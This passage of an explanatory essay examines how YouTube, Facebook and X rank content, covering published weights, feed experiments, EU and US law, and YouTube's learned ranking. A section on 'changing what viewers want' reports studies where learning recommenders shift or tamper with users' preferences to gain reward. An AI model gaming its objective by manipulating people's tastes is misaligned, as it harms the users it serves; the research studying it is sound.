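Immorlica and colleagues also find that when viewers are alike, making tricks take more effort lowers the average quality of what people watch. Creators still need the tricks to win, so they put more effort into them and have less left for quality. They suggest that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would then waste less effort working out how to game them. This advice depends on viewers being able to tell in advance whether a video is worth watching, but the Reply Girls prospered because viewers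 could not.

The model predicts that quality and tricks will go together, since a creator who uses tricks needs quality to make up for them. Immorlica and colleagues checked this against a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users described tweets from their own feeds. They measured tricks by the author's anger and quality by the number of "favourites". In Twitter's engagement-ranked feed, the correlation was 0.13, which is weak but very unlikely to be chance. In the chronological feed it was 0.09, and for non-political tweets in that feed it was practically zero.

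This data comes from a real platform, but it is a poor test of the theory. Favourites are themselves an engagement signal, so the same correlation would appear if angry tweets attracted more of them and quality had no effect. YouTube's history gives better evidence that creators respond to what a ranker rewards, from the copied tags of 2011 to the padded videos of the watch-time years. It does not show whether viewers ended up worse off than they would have with random recommendations, a comparison YouTube has never published.

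### Changing what viewers want

A recommender can improve its results by predicting people better, but also by making them easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the incentive to make people more predictable. A news service might drive away readers with varied tastes, or turn those who stay into loyal followers of a single topic. Either would make its click predictions more accurate, which is the only goal its designers gave it.

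Whether a system pursues such a strategy depends on how it learns. A system that learns only from the immediate response to each recommendation is not rewarded for what a person clicks next month, so it behaves as if the incentive were not there. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive "hidden" and found that an outer layer of selection can reveal it. In their main method, they trained a population of recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. A recommender whose earlier choices had made its users more predictable would score well and be copied.

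They tested this on a simulated news service, where showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic and could change how often that user came back. Users' tastes therefore drifted under any recommender. Selection made this drift faster and larger, but only once the recommenders' accuracy passed about 60 per cent. Moving the recommenders between groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, removed the problem in two simpler tests but not on the news service.

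Making a system short-sighted also doesn't reliably stop it from sacrificing immediate reward for later gain. In one of the simpler tests, Q-learning, a common learning method, still learned to do this in three of five runs, even though it was set to ignore all future rewards.

YouTube's 2019 ranker predicted responses to one recommendation at a time, so its training did not directly reward changing people's tastes. But engineers who try many versions of a ranker and keep whichever does best over several weeks could in principle adopt one that succeeds partly by changing people's tastes, without knowing it.

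The incentive is more direct in reinforcement learning, where later rewards count too. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a reinforcement learning recommender to offer simulated users 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They built in one effect suggested by research on social media, which was that seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side.

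The recommender learned to exploit the built-in effect. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the series inferring their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and for the rest it showed them left-wing articles, which they had become keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did neither with centrists, because the effect did not apply to them.

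Showing articles that a user is less likely to click can increase total clicks if it changes what the user clicks later. Suppose a user clicks 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. Showing eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses 2.4 clicks on average. If that raises the user's click rate on left-wing articles to 60 per cent, the next 15 left-wing articles bring in 3 extra clicks on average.

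Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it would have made different recommendations had they not affected people's preferences. A recommender can meet this definition without any concept of manipulation. They found that a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source, got about as many clicks. Manipulation therefore brought little benefit here, but repeated training still produced it.

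In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to measure such changes and discourage them. Their simulated users drifted towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. The table shows how well each recommender's choices suited users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

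| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best on the usual measure, but its users had changed so much that their earlier selves would have got nothing from its recommendations. The short-sighted recommender had a milder effect of the same kind. Adding the last two measures to the training objective largely prevented this change, but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent.

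Each of these simulations contains users whose tastes the recommender can change, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting where manipulation would increase the recommender's reward. The results show that certain learning methods will find a manipulative strategy if one exists, but not that one exists on YouTube. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice, and no study published since appears to show a deployed recommender learning to change people's tastes to increase its reward. The single-session experiments on a copy of YouTube were too short to detect a strategy that takes months to work.

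### Stopping before the maximum

An obvious objection is that no real ranker fully optimizes its objective, because it chooses from a few hundred candidates with imperfect predictions and engineers keep revising its formula. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a designer who stopped optimizing at the right moment would have gained 4 points and lost nothing.

How much it helps to choose from fewer videos depends on what the pull is like. In the bell-curve model, doing so shrinks both gains and losses but never turns one into the other. Choosing from 10 videos instead of 1,000 reduces the loss in the worst case from 0.40 to 0.19, but it also reduces the gain in the case before it from 1.45 to 0.69.

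Choosing from a shorter list works better against clickbait that is rare but outscores every other video. Suppose one video in a hundred is clickbait of this kind, and that it is no better or worse than the rest on average. The best-scoring of 10 videos has an expected value of about 1.39, and the best-scoring of 100 only about 0.92, because a list of 100 is far more likely to contain clickbait.

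Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a designer can keep making progress by regularly changing the objective to cover whichever attributes matter most at the time. In their example, the designer measures revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5, then stops. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the designer can respond. The designer also needs to notice that diversity and well-being have fallen, even though the objective left them out because they were hard to measure.

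YouTube has slowly added satisfaction signals and demoted certain videos, which looks like a loose version of this remedy. Seven years passed between the switch to watch time and the wider demotion of borderline videos, whereas thereplygirl had imitators within months.

### Viewers who leave

Another reply is that a company cannot make its viewers miserable for long, because they will leave, and the drop in retention would lead the company to correct the proxy. Facebook's two-year experiment supports this, since users who saw more clickbait were more active at first but less active later.

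In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the correction comes late because the viewer in the earlier table keeps visiting until the net benefit has fallen from 4 to zero. Across many viewers the signal is more gradual, because those with better alternatives leave first. Suppose three people have alternatives worth 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 per video, with v still at 3 and q at 0.5. With no moreishness (p = 0), all three visit and watch two videos each. When p is 0.5, two visit and watch three each. When p is 0.8, only one visits and watches six.

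The total is six videos in each case. A company that tracked the average session would think its service had become three times as engaging, and one that tracked total viewing would see no change. It would have to count visitors to learn that two of the three had left. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the number of users. They also recommend surveying people about whether longer sessions leave them happier. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

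Retention is most useful as a proxy when viewers have good alternatives. It reflects only the harms that viewers notice and object to, so it misses false beliefs and harm to other people. If a recommender has changed what people want, high retention may be a result of that problem.

### Which preferences count

A more basic objection is that these models assume there is a correct answer to what a viewer wants. Kleinberg and colleagues treat what a viewer wants on reflection as what he really wants. But a man who thinks he ought to watch lectures may be better off relaxing with football. The bell-curve model also requires someone to decide which part of a video's appeal is value and which is pull.

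It is even harder to say which changes of taste are bad. People come to love opera or lose interest in politics, sometimes because of a good video, and few would want a recommender to prevent that. Krueger and colleagues therefore usually prefer to give a system no incentive to change users' preferences, rather than an incentive to preserve them.

Carroll and colleagues compare users' tastes with those they would have developed under random recommendations, as a stand-in for how tastes develop naturally. This would be a strange baseline on YouTube, because a random selection from billions of videos would consist mostly of ones almost nobody has watched, and a real person would probably close the page before developing any tastes. Carroll and colleagues accept that their baselines will flag some harmless changes, and they treat a large departure from them as a reason to investigate a recommender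 before releasing it, not as proof of manipulation.

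## Feeds ranked by other objectives, 2018 to 2026

YouTube has never published the weights in its combination function, and no outside researcher has been able to change what its ranker rewards and see how real viewers respond. Facebook and X also rank their feeds by combining predictions of how someone would respond to each post, but a former employee leaked Facebook's weights in 2021, and X has published its own. Researchers have also reordered the social media feeds of people who agreed to take part in experiments.

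### Facebook's points system

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favour exchanges between people, which it called "meaningful social interactions", over passive reading and watching. It accepted that people would watch less as a result. Zuckerberg said that month that showing fewer viral videos had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day.

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal published the point values used in the new objective, from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without comment earned five. A substantial comment or a reshare with added text earned thirty. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how closely the people were connected.

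Suppose a photograph of someone's new kitchen gets 40 likes and one "love", which earns it 45 points. A post accusing the local council of corruption gets 5 likes, 6 angry reactions and 4 long comments, which earns it 155. The points are the same whether the four comments are a conversation or an argument.

Facebook's researchers concluded that the change had unhealthy side effects on politics and news. They found that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed what they posted. One party's social media team in Poland estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. A party has reason to blame Facebook for its tone, but the estimate fits what YouTube's video makers had done under earlier objectives.

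Facebook's weight for the angry reaction has the best-documented history of any single weight. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that, starting in 2017, Facebook had counted every emoji reaction as five likes. Facebook cut "angry" to four likes in 2018, then to one and a half in 2020, and to zero in September of that year. By 2019, its data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts containing misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

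People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week in 2020, against 63 billion likes, so even at five points each these clicks were worth only about 3 per cent as much as the likes. The weight still mattered because the clicks were concentrated on a small set of posts, many of them political. Facebook set the weight to zero three years after introducing it. Its data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and used Facebook as much as before.

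### The weights X has published

Twitter, as X was then called, released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, considered the engagement formula the most important part of the release. It was not in the code, because the company adjusts the weights often and stores them elsewhere, so Twitter had to publish them separately. The score for a post is a weighted sum:

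S = Σₖ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that this viewer will respond in way k, and wₖ is the weight on that response. The model and its training data stayed private.

X published more code in 2025 and in January 2026, but left out the weights it was using. A Cornell computer scientist called the January version "redacted", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X added the working weights on 13 August 2026, as Antipov reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). The table compares some of these weights, as copied in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), with the 2023 figures from Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) and from *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.

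| Predicted response | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | – | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

In 2023, a single weight of −74 covered muting, blocking and asking to see less of something. The 2026 formula has no separate weight for a reply that the author answers, but it adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the viewer and the author follow each other.

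The August figures are weights that multiply predictions for one viewer, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, explains. Many people misread them as an exchange rate and worked out that one report cancels 468 likes. But if the model gives a viewer a 0.01 per cent chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.0234 points, which a 4.7 per cent chance of a like would make up. The weights are also set partly to allow for how rare a response is. Copying a link, for example, has a high weight partly because hardly anyone does it.

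As with YouTube's formula, the effect of each weight depends on how widely the predictions vary. If the chance of a like ranges from 1 to 15 per cent across one viewer's candidates, and the chance of a reply from 0.1 to 1 per cent, likes can move a score by 0.07. Replies could move it by 0.12 under the 2023 weights, but can move it by only 0.045 under the August 2026 weights. In this example, replies mattered more than likes in 2023 and matter less in 2026. They would still matter more in 2026 if the range for likes were narrow enough.

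The weights have also kept changing. Peter Mick, an X user who follows each release, recorded five weights for "not interested" between August and late November or early December 2026, which went from −43.2 to −55.72. The penalty grew in absolute terms, which is how Mick presents it in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, but it shrank relative to a like, whose weight rose from 0.5 to 0.708. A "not interested" offset 86 likes in August and 79 by the last of these releases.

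X's 2023 code based ranking on payment as well as engagement. It multiplied the scores of authors who paid for a blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found that these boosts no longer ran in the 2025 release. The ranking model still takes as input whether an author has paid, but the release does not show whether the model ranks paying authors higher.

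Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code until they reached something X had not released. They found 13 such gaps. One was the production values of 30 ranking weights, a gap the August release has since largely filled. Another concerns labels such as "spam" and "low quality", which X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts. The code can filter posts by some of these labels but never defines them, so outsiders can't see what the labels cover, as with YouTube's classifiers for borderline videos.

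### What people engage with and what they say they want

The Facebook documents and X's weights show what the two companies chose to reward. To find out whether people want the resulting rankings, researchers have to ask them about posts from their own feeds.

Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and others studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected posts from each person's engagement-ranked timeline and from a chronological timeline of the accounts they followed. Each person then rated the posts for themselves instead of guessing what an average user would think. Their 2025 paper, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, reports that Twitter's ranking amplified angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Among political posts, 62 per cent of those in the engagement-ranked timeline expressed anger, compared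 with 52 per cent in the chronological timeline, and 46 per cent attacked the other side, compared with 38 per cent. People said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents.

They slightly preferred the ranker's choices overall but liked its political choices 0.18 standard deviations less than the chronological ones. Engagement therefore predicted what people wanted reasonably well in general but poorly in politics, which is close to what platform staff had reported at the 2024 workshop.

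The team then reordered the same posts by how much each person said they wanted to see them. The reordered feed contained less anger and hostility. But much of the reduction came from showing fewer posts from the other side, which people rated low whether or not the posts were hostile. Ranking by stated preference may therefore strengthen echo chambers.

A smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), compared the quality of news that Americans aged 18 to 24 said they wanted with the quality of the posts they engaged with in a mock feed. It measured quality using a rating agency's scores for news sources. Of the 38 people who passed the earlier checks, 34 showed a gap, typically engaging with low-quality posts while saying they wanted reliable ones.

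Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 of those who showed a gap and asked them to design a feed for an imaginary person. The feeds were higher in quality than one that maximised engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying. Designing for someone else was meant to stop participants from giving answers that made them look good, but it may also have made them stricter than they would be for themselves.

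Another approach is to ask people about their values instead of individual posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people set a weight on each value in a psychological scheme of basic values, and ranked posts by how strongly they expressed those values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants built feeds that matched their values and differed greatly from the engagement-ranked ones. People don't have to rate every post with this approach, but a feed that matches their values could leave them hearing mainly from others who share those values.

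### Changing the feed for weeks or months

Ratings of a feed don't measure how it affects people. The largest test of those effects took place around the 2020 American election, when academics working with Meta moved randomly chosen users to a chronological feed for three months. Guess and colleagues reported the results for about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram in Science in 2023.

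The people who were moved spent much less time on both services. On Facebook, the share of political posts in their feeds rose by about 15 per cent and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by about 69 per cent, while uncivil posts fell by nearly half. Their political attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, did not detectably change.

A chronological feed switches off everything the ranker does, including the demotion of unreliable sources, which is probably why untrustworthy posts increased. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding engagement. Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in Science in 2024 that Facebook had emergency measures against misinformation in place during part of the study, so the ordinary feed used for comparison was moderated more strictly than usual during that time.

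In an independent experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Nature, 2026). Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several political questions, such as the investigations into Donald Trump, but moving the other way did not make users less conservative. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching to the chronological feed.

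This could help explain why Guess and colleagues found no change. Nearly all their participants had used ranked feeds for years, and a chronological feed still shows posts from accounts that an earlier ranker helped them find. The same problem affects YouTube studies that treat a subscription as evidence of the viewer's own taste.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Tiziano Piccardi and others tested a narrower change, which makes its effect easier to interpret. Their browser extension intercepted posts before X displayed them, sent them to a server for scoring, and reordered them. A language model scored political posts for hostility to the other party and for antidemocratic attitudes. The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 election campaign with 1,256 participants. Some saw fewer hostile posts, some saw more,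 and control groups saw posts in the usual order.

Seeing fewer hostile posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder. Democrats and Republicans reacted alike. The researchers compare this effect to about three years of change in such feelings in the United States. The effect is still small for any one person, and ten days is too short to tell whether it would grow, fade or stay the same.

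The experiment didn't need X's permission because the extension worked on posts that had already reached the user's browser. But it could only reorder or hold back posts that X had selected, so it tested a change to ranking, not to candidate generation.

### Replies and ragebait

In the 2023 weights, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and people often reply to a post because it annoys them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) examined what this does to a feed. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and tradition, and collected each person's ranked "For You" feed and their feed of only the accounts they followed.

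Posts from followed accounts tended to express the values people said they held, while posts the ranker amplified tended to go against those values. In an article for Stuff, the researchers write that X was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe.

The paper traces the mismatch to replies. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they replied disproportionately to posts that did not. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, according to Gault's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The university's own summary, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), says more broadly that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but that is true of replies and not of engagement as a whole.

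Under the weights published in 2023, a small share of interactions could strongly affect ranking. If a viewer has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's post and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to it, the post scores 0.127. If the same viewer has a 1 per cent chance of liking a politician's provocative post and a 2 per cent chance of replying angrily, that post scores 0.275 and ranks first, although the viewer is ten times as likely to like the friend's post as to reply to the politician's. Under the August 2026 weights, the friend's post ranks first by a small margin, with a score of 0.110 against 0.105.

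The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. The effect was stronger for Democrats, which could also be because the ranked feed amplifies right-leaning posts. In the audit of X with 1,120 AI-driven accounts, Morosini and colleagues found that it did so for every type of user, so a Democrat would see more disagreeable posts without ever replying to one. The ranked feed also had 39 per cent more toxic posts than the chronological one. The increase was 80 per cent for left-leaning accounts, with no significant difference for right-leaning accounts. Both explanations may be partly right, since people can only reply angrily to posts they are shown.

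Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that X had since cut its recommendations of ragebait by an order of magnitude, according to 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026). The report gives no data for this. X has also written labels for posts designed to draw replies, and a rule that gives them no points for their predicted replies. Mick could not confirm from the public code that the final switch for this rule was turned on.

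Any such rule depends on recognising ragebait, which even people find hard. In a study by Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026), *From Detection to Characterization*, two people judged 200 Japanese posts on X and agreed on 78.5 per cent of them. The team's classifier marked 6.4 per cent of about 17 million reposted posts as ragebait, and those posts spread faster than the rest. The data can't show how much of this difference was due to the ranker and how much to people's readiness to share what angers them.

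### When likes make up for missing replies

A September 2026 paper by Li and Gao appears to reach the opposite conclusion about replies. They classify likes and reposts as fast reactions, which take one click, and replies and quotations as slow ones, which require reading and writing. Among tweets with equal total engagement in a collection from the 2024 election, replies made up 33 per cent of engagement for tweets linking to low-credibility sites and 46 per cent for tweets linking to credible ones.

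Their objection is to adding the predictions together. In a weighted sum, one response can replace another at a fixed rate, wⱼ/wᵢ, however little there is of the second. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility. The following example uses three responses and invented predictions:

| | Like | Repost | Reply | Score, 2023 weights | Score, August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.104 | 0.095 |
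| Post B | 3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.088 | 0.045 |

Post A ranks higher because of one-click reactions, although almost nobody is likely to reply to it. Cutting the weight on replies, as X did, widens its lead.

Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranker, fitted simulated users to the election data, and tried different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility tweets and sometimes increased it. They had more success with a threshold rule, which scales down a tweet's score unless the model predicts enough replies and quotations. If the rule halved the score of any post with less than a 0.3 per cent chance of a reply, A's score would fall to 0.052 and B would rank first. In the simulation, the threshold rule moved exposure away from low-credibility tweets without reducing total engagement, and this finding held across 46 robustness checks.

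The rule treats a reply as a sign of thought, but Epstein and colleagues' data suggest that it is often a sign of irritation. A threshold based on replies might therefore both reduce misinformation and increase ragebait. The two papers measure different failures, one concerning source credibility and the other the viewer's values, and a single weight on replies can't correct both. Li and Gao's result comes from simulated users, who may not react to a reordered feed as real people would.

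### Which findings apply to video

The evidence about incentives probably carries over best to video recommendations. Political parties changed their posts when Facebook changed the points it gave to different kinds of engagement, just as video makers had adapted to ranking by clicks and minutes watched. Facebook's removal of the weight on angry reactions also resembles YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos, since neither company ended up with less activity.

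The side effect that Milli and colleagues found should worry anyone who wants YouTube to rely more on surveys. Survey ratings of political videos are likely to reflect agreement too, so giving those ratings more weight might show viewers fewer videos that enrage them but also fewer that challenge their views. This hardly matters for videos about cookery or bicycle repair.

The ragebait loop on X is harder to apply to a watch-next panel, which offers no way to reply to a suggestion. People can comment under a video, but YouTube's 2019 paper does not list comments among the responses its ranker predicted. An annoyed viewer may close the video, which lowers its watch time, whereas on X an annoyed reply raised a post's score. But a viewer who watches to the end in anger adds as many minutes as one who enjoys the video, and watch time does not distinguish between them, though a reply might. YouTube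 could have a weaker version of the loop that is harder to detect.

Reposts also matter less for a watch-next panel. On X, a repost shows a post to the person's followers, so a ranker that rewards reposts also changes what other people see. The panel has no direct equivalent, though people share links to videos elsewhere.

Li and Gao's argument applies to sums, but YouTube's 2019 combination function multiplied its predictions. If post A's chance of a reply fell from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, its 2023 score on X would drop by 12 per cent. If the predictions were multiplied instead, and the reply prediction had an exponent of 1, the score would drop by 90 per cent. Multiplication makes it much harder for one high prediction to make up for a very low one. It helps less when the low prediction hardly varies between videos, as may be true of average star ratings.

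The chronological experiments have no counterpart for the panel, because there is no natural order in which to list billions of videos after the current one. Researchers could instead compare YouTube's panel with one based only on the current video, or with one ranked by predicted ratings. To try ranking by predicted ratings, they could use a browser extension like Piccardi's to reorder the suggestions YouTube has already sent.

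### Legal duties in Europe

Several duties in the European Union's Digital Services Act affect what platforms choose to optimise, though the Act does not prescribe an objective. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, with the reasons for their relative importance. It does not require numerical weights, so a company could comply by writing that it considers watch time and satisfaction, without disclosing how many minutes of watch time count as much as one star in a viewer's rating.

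Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube, Facebook and X, have further duties. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, public health and minors, and list recommender design as a factor. These risks include harm to people who never used the service, which viewer signals don't measure. Article 38 requires at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling. A watch-next panel could meet this requirement more easily than a homepage, since its main signal is already the current video. Without profiling, the panel could still rank videos by their average watch time across all viewers, and so still use watch time as a proxy for satisfaction.

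Under Article 40, approved researchers can request non-public data to study these risks, and regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommender works. The Act does not mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer argue that it does not rule out a request for code. They list what a researcher would need to request from X, including the production values of its settings and the instructions given to Grok. The equivalent for YouTube would be the weights in the combination function, the distribution of each prediction, and the logs from before 2019.

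Enforcement has so far concentrated on matters other than ranking. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million over the design of its paid checkmark, its advertising archive and its handling of researchers' data requests. But in early 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to cover the switch to a recommender based on Grok. In February it also issued preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommender, broke the Act. Preliminary findings are a formal accusation, which the company can answer before the Commission decides.

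### Courts and state laws in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law, and much of the argument there is about whether a ranking is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content rules. It expressly left open whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". A ranker that only predicts clicks might therefore have weaker constitutional protection than one that also demotes borderline videos.

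The other main question is whether Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, also covers recommendations. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking "challenge". The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech and that Section 230 did not protect them. The appeals court in Richmond took the opposite view in 2025, in a case about Facebook's recommendation of extremist posts. Under *Moody* and the Philadelphia ruling together, a platform that insists a ranking is its own expression weakens its claim that the ranking only passes on other people's.

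State laws have focused on children. In 2024, New York and California both passed laws that forbid services from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. New York's attorney general had to write rules before the law could take effect, and proposed them in September 2025. The same month, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand. California's law, as passed, requires services to estimate their users' ages starting in January 2027.

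Both laws define an addictive feed mainly by its use of information about the user, on the assumption that personalisation is what makes a feed hard to leave. They would cover a feed that ranked posts by a teenager's own survey ratings as well as one that ranked by predicted outrage, but might not cover a list based on general popularity.

State attorneys general have also challenged platform design in court. DiResta and Kramer (2026) report in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that almost all of them took on Meta, which agreed to new features and settings for teenagers. They note that Meta had said for years that its apps would break if it made them much safer.

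## From hand-set weights to learned ranking policies, 2019 to 2026

Employees at Facebook and X chose the weights in their ranking formulas, so anyone who obtains the weights can at least read them. YouTube's engineers also set their weights by hand in 2019. A small neural network now combines the predictions, so a list of hand-set weights would no longer explain the order of the watch-next panel. The network learns how to combine the predictions from what viewers do after seeing its recommendations.

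The method is reinforcement learning, which Christakopoulou and colleagues also used for their satisfaction rewards. Engineers choose the reward, and training adjusts a policy to earn more of it over a series of recommendations, because there is no correct list to copy.

### First uses at YouTube

YouTube first described this method for choosing candidates. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to pick from millions of videos. The policy was one of many candidate generators, and a separate model still ranked the results for the homepage and the watch-next panel. Unclicked suggestions received no reward. For clicked ones, the reward reflected various viewer activities over the following 4 to 10 hours, but the paper doesn't list the activities or their weights.

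The policy had to learn from logs that other recommenders had produced. Chen and colleagues simulated the bias this can cause, using ten videos worth 1 to 10 points and an old recommender that showed the worst video 10 times in 55 and the best only once. A policy that ignored this imbalance learned to choose each video in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old recommender showed it, so it picked the best one only 4.5 per cent of the time. The policy learned to choose the best video every time when each example was weighted by the new policy's probability of choosing that video divided by the old recommender's, a correction that Christakopoulou and colleagues later used too.

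On YouTube, the correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most frequently chosen videos. Viewing time did not change significantly, but people watched 0.53 per cent more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of greater enjoyment. The increase could also mean that people gave up on videos slightly sooner.

Another correction allowed for the fact that a candidate generator supplies a list and does not need to stake everything on one video. If the policy gives a video probability π in a single draw, the video's chance of appearing at least once in K draws is 1 − (1 − π)^K. Training on this chance instead of π multiplies each adjustment by:

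K(1 − π)^(K−1)

When K is 16, the multiplier is about 13.8 for a video with a probability of 1 per cent, but only 0.56 for one at 20 per cent. Training therefore promotes a good video quickly until it is likely to make the list, then leaves room for others. Using this multiplier raised viewing time by 0.85 per cent, the largest gain in the paper.

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, added long-term value to the ranking score on YouTube's homepage. They replaced the existing ranker's prediction of engagement with each video with an estimate that also included engagement on later visits, and left the rest of the score unchanged. A video expected to bring 6 minutes now and 20 later would rank above one expected to bring 10 now and 12 later. In a three-week live test, sessions had significantly more engagement time.

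Systems that looked further ahead still optimized for engagement. The longer horizon also gave them a more direct incentive to shift people's tastes, as the recommenders in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation did.

### The Learned Ranking Function

The Learned Ranking Function replaced the combination function. Wu and colleagues launched it first on the watch page, then on the homepage and in Shorts. It takes the multitask model's predictions and some features of the viewer and the video, and produces one score per candidate. The network is small, with roughly ten thousand parameters, and trains continuously on the past few days of data from a small share of traffic, such as 1 per cent.

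Its main goal is to maximise viewers' satisfaction with what they watch, added up over time. Wu and colleagues say this measure is similar to the one in Christakopoulou and colleagues' work on satisfaction rewards, so it presumably relies on predicted survey answers. Other objectives, which Wu and colleagues don't name, must stay above minimum levels.

To score a whole list, the system assumes viewers read it from the top. At each video, the viewer clicks, gives up on the list, or moves on to the next one. The network estimates the chance of a click (c) and of giving up (a) for each video.

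It also estimates what a click would add. Someone who leaves the panel without clicking may go to the homepage and find something good there, so leaving has a value too. The "lift" of a video is the future reward expected if the viewer clicks on it, minus the future reward expected if the viewer leaves the panel. The score is then:

score = c/(c + a) × lift

Wu and colleagues prove that sorting by this score gives the best possible order for a single objective if the model's assumptions about viewers hold. One of these assumptions is that future reward depends on which video the viewer clicks and not on the other videos in the list.

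An invented example shows why giving up matters. Video A has a 10 per cent chance of a click and a 5 per cent chance of making the viewer give up, perhaps because its thumbnail is lurid. For video B, the chances are 6 per cent and 1 per cent. Both have a lift of 6. Multiplying the click rate by the lift puts A first, with 0.60 against 0.36, but the formula puts B first, with 5.1 against 4.0. If these are the only two videos, the expected lift is 0.918 with B first and 0.906 with A first, because A drives away some people who would have clicked on B.

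Subtracting the value of leaving can also change the order of the videos. Suppose c/(c + a) is 0.8 for one video and 0.6 for another, and the future rewards after a click are 10 and 13. Without the subtraction, the first video ranks higher, with a score of 8.0 against 7.8. If leaving the panel has a value of 8, the lifts are 2 and 5, and the second video ranks higher, with a score of 3.0 against 1.6.

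The first version YouTube launched used the ordinary click rate and the lift. It beat the previous formula, whose weights an automated search had tuned, by 0.21 per cent on the main satisfaction measure (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.38). Adding the model of how people read the list and give up brought a further 0.66 per cent (0.60 to 0.72), a larger gain than learning to combine the predictions had brought.

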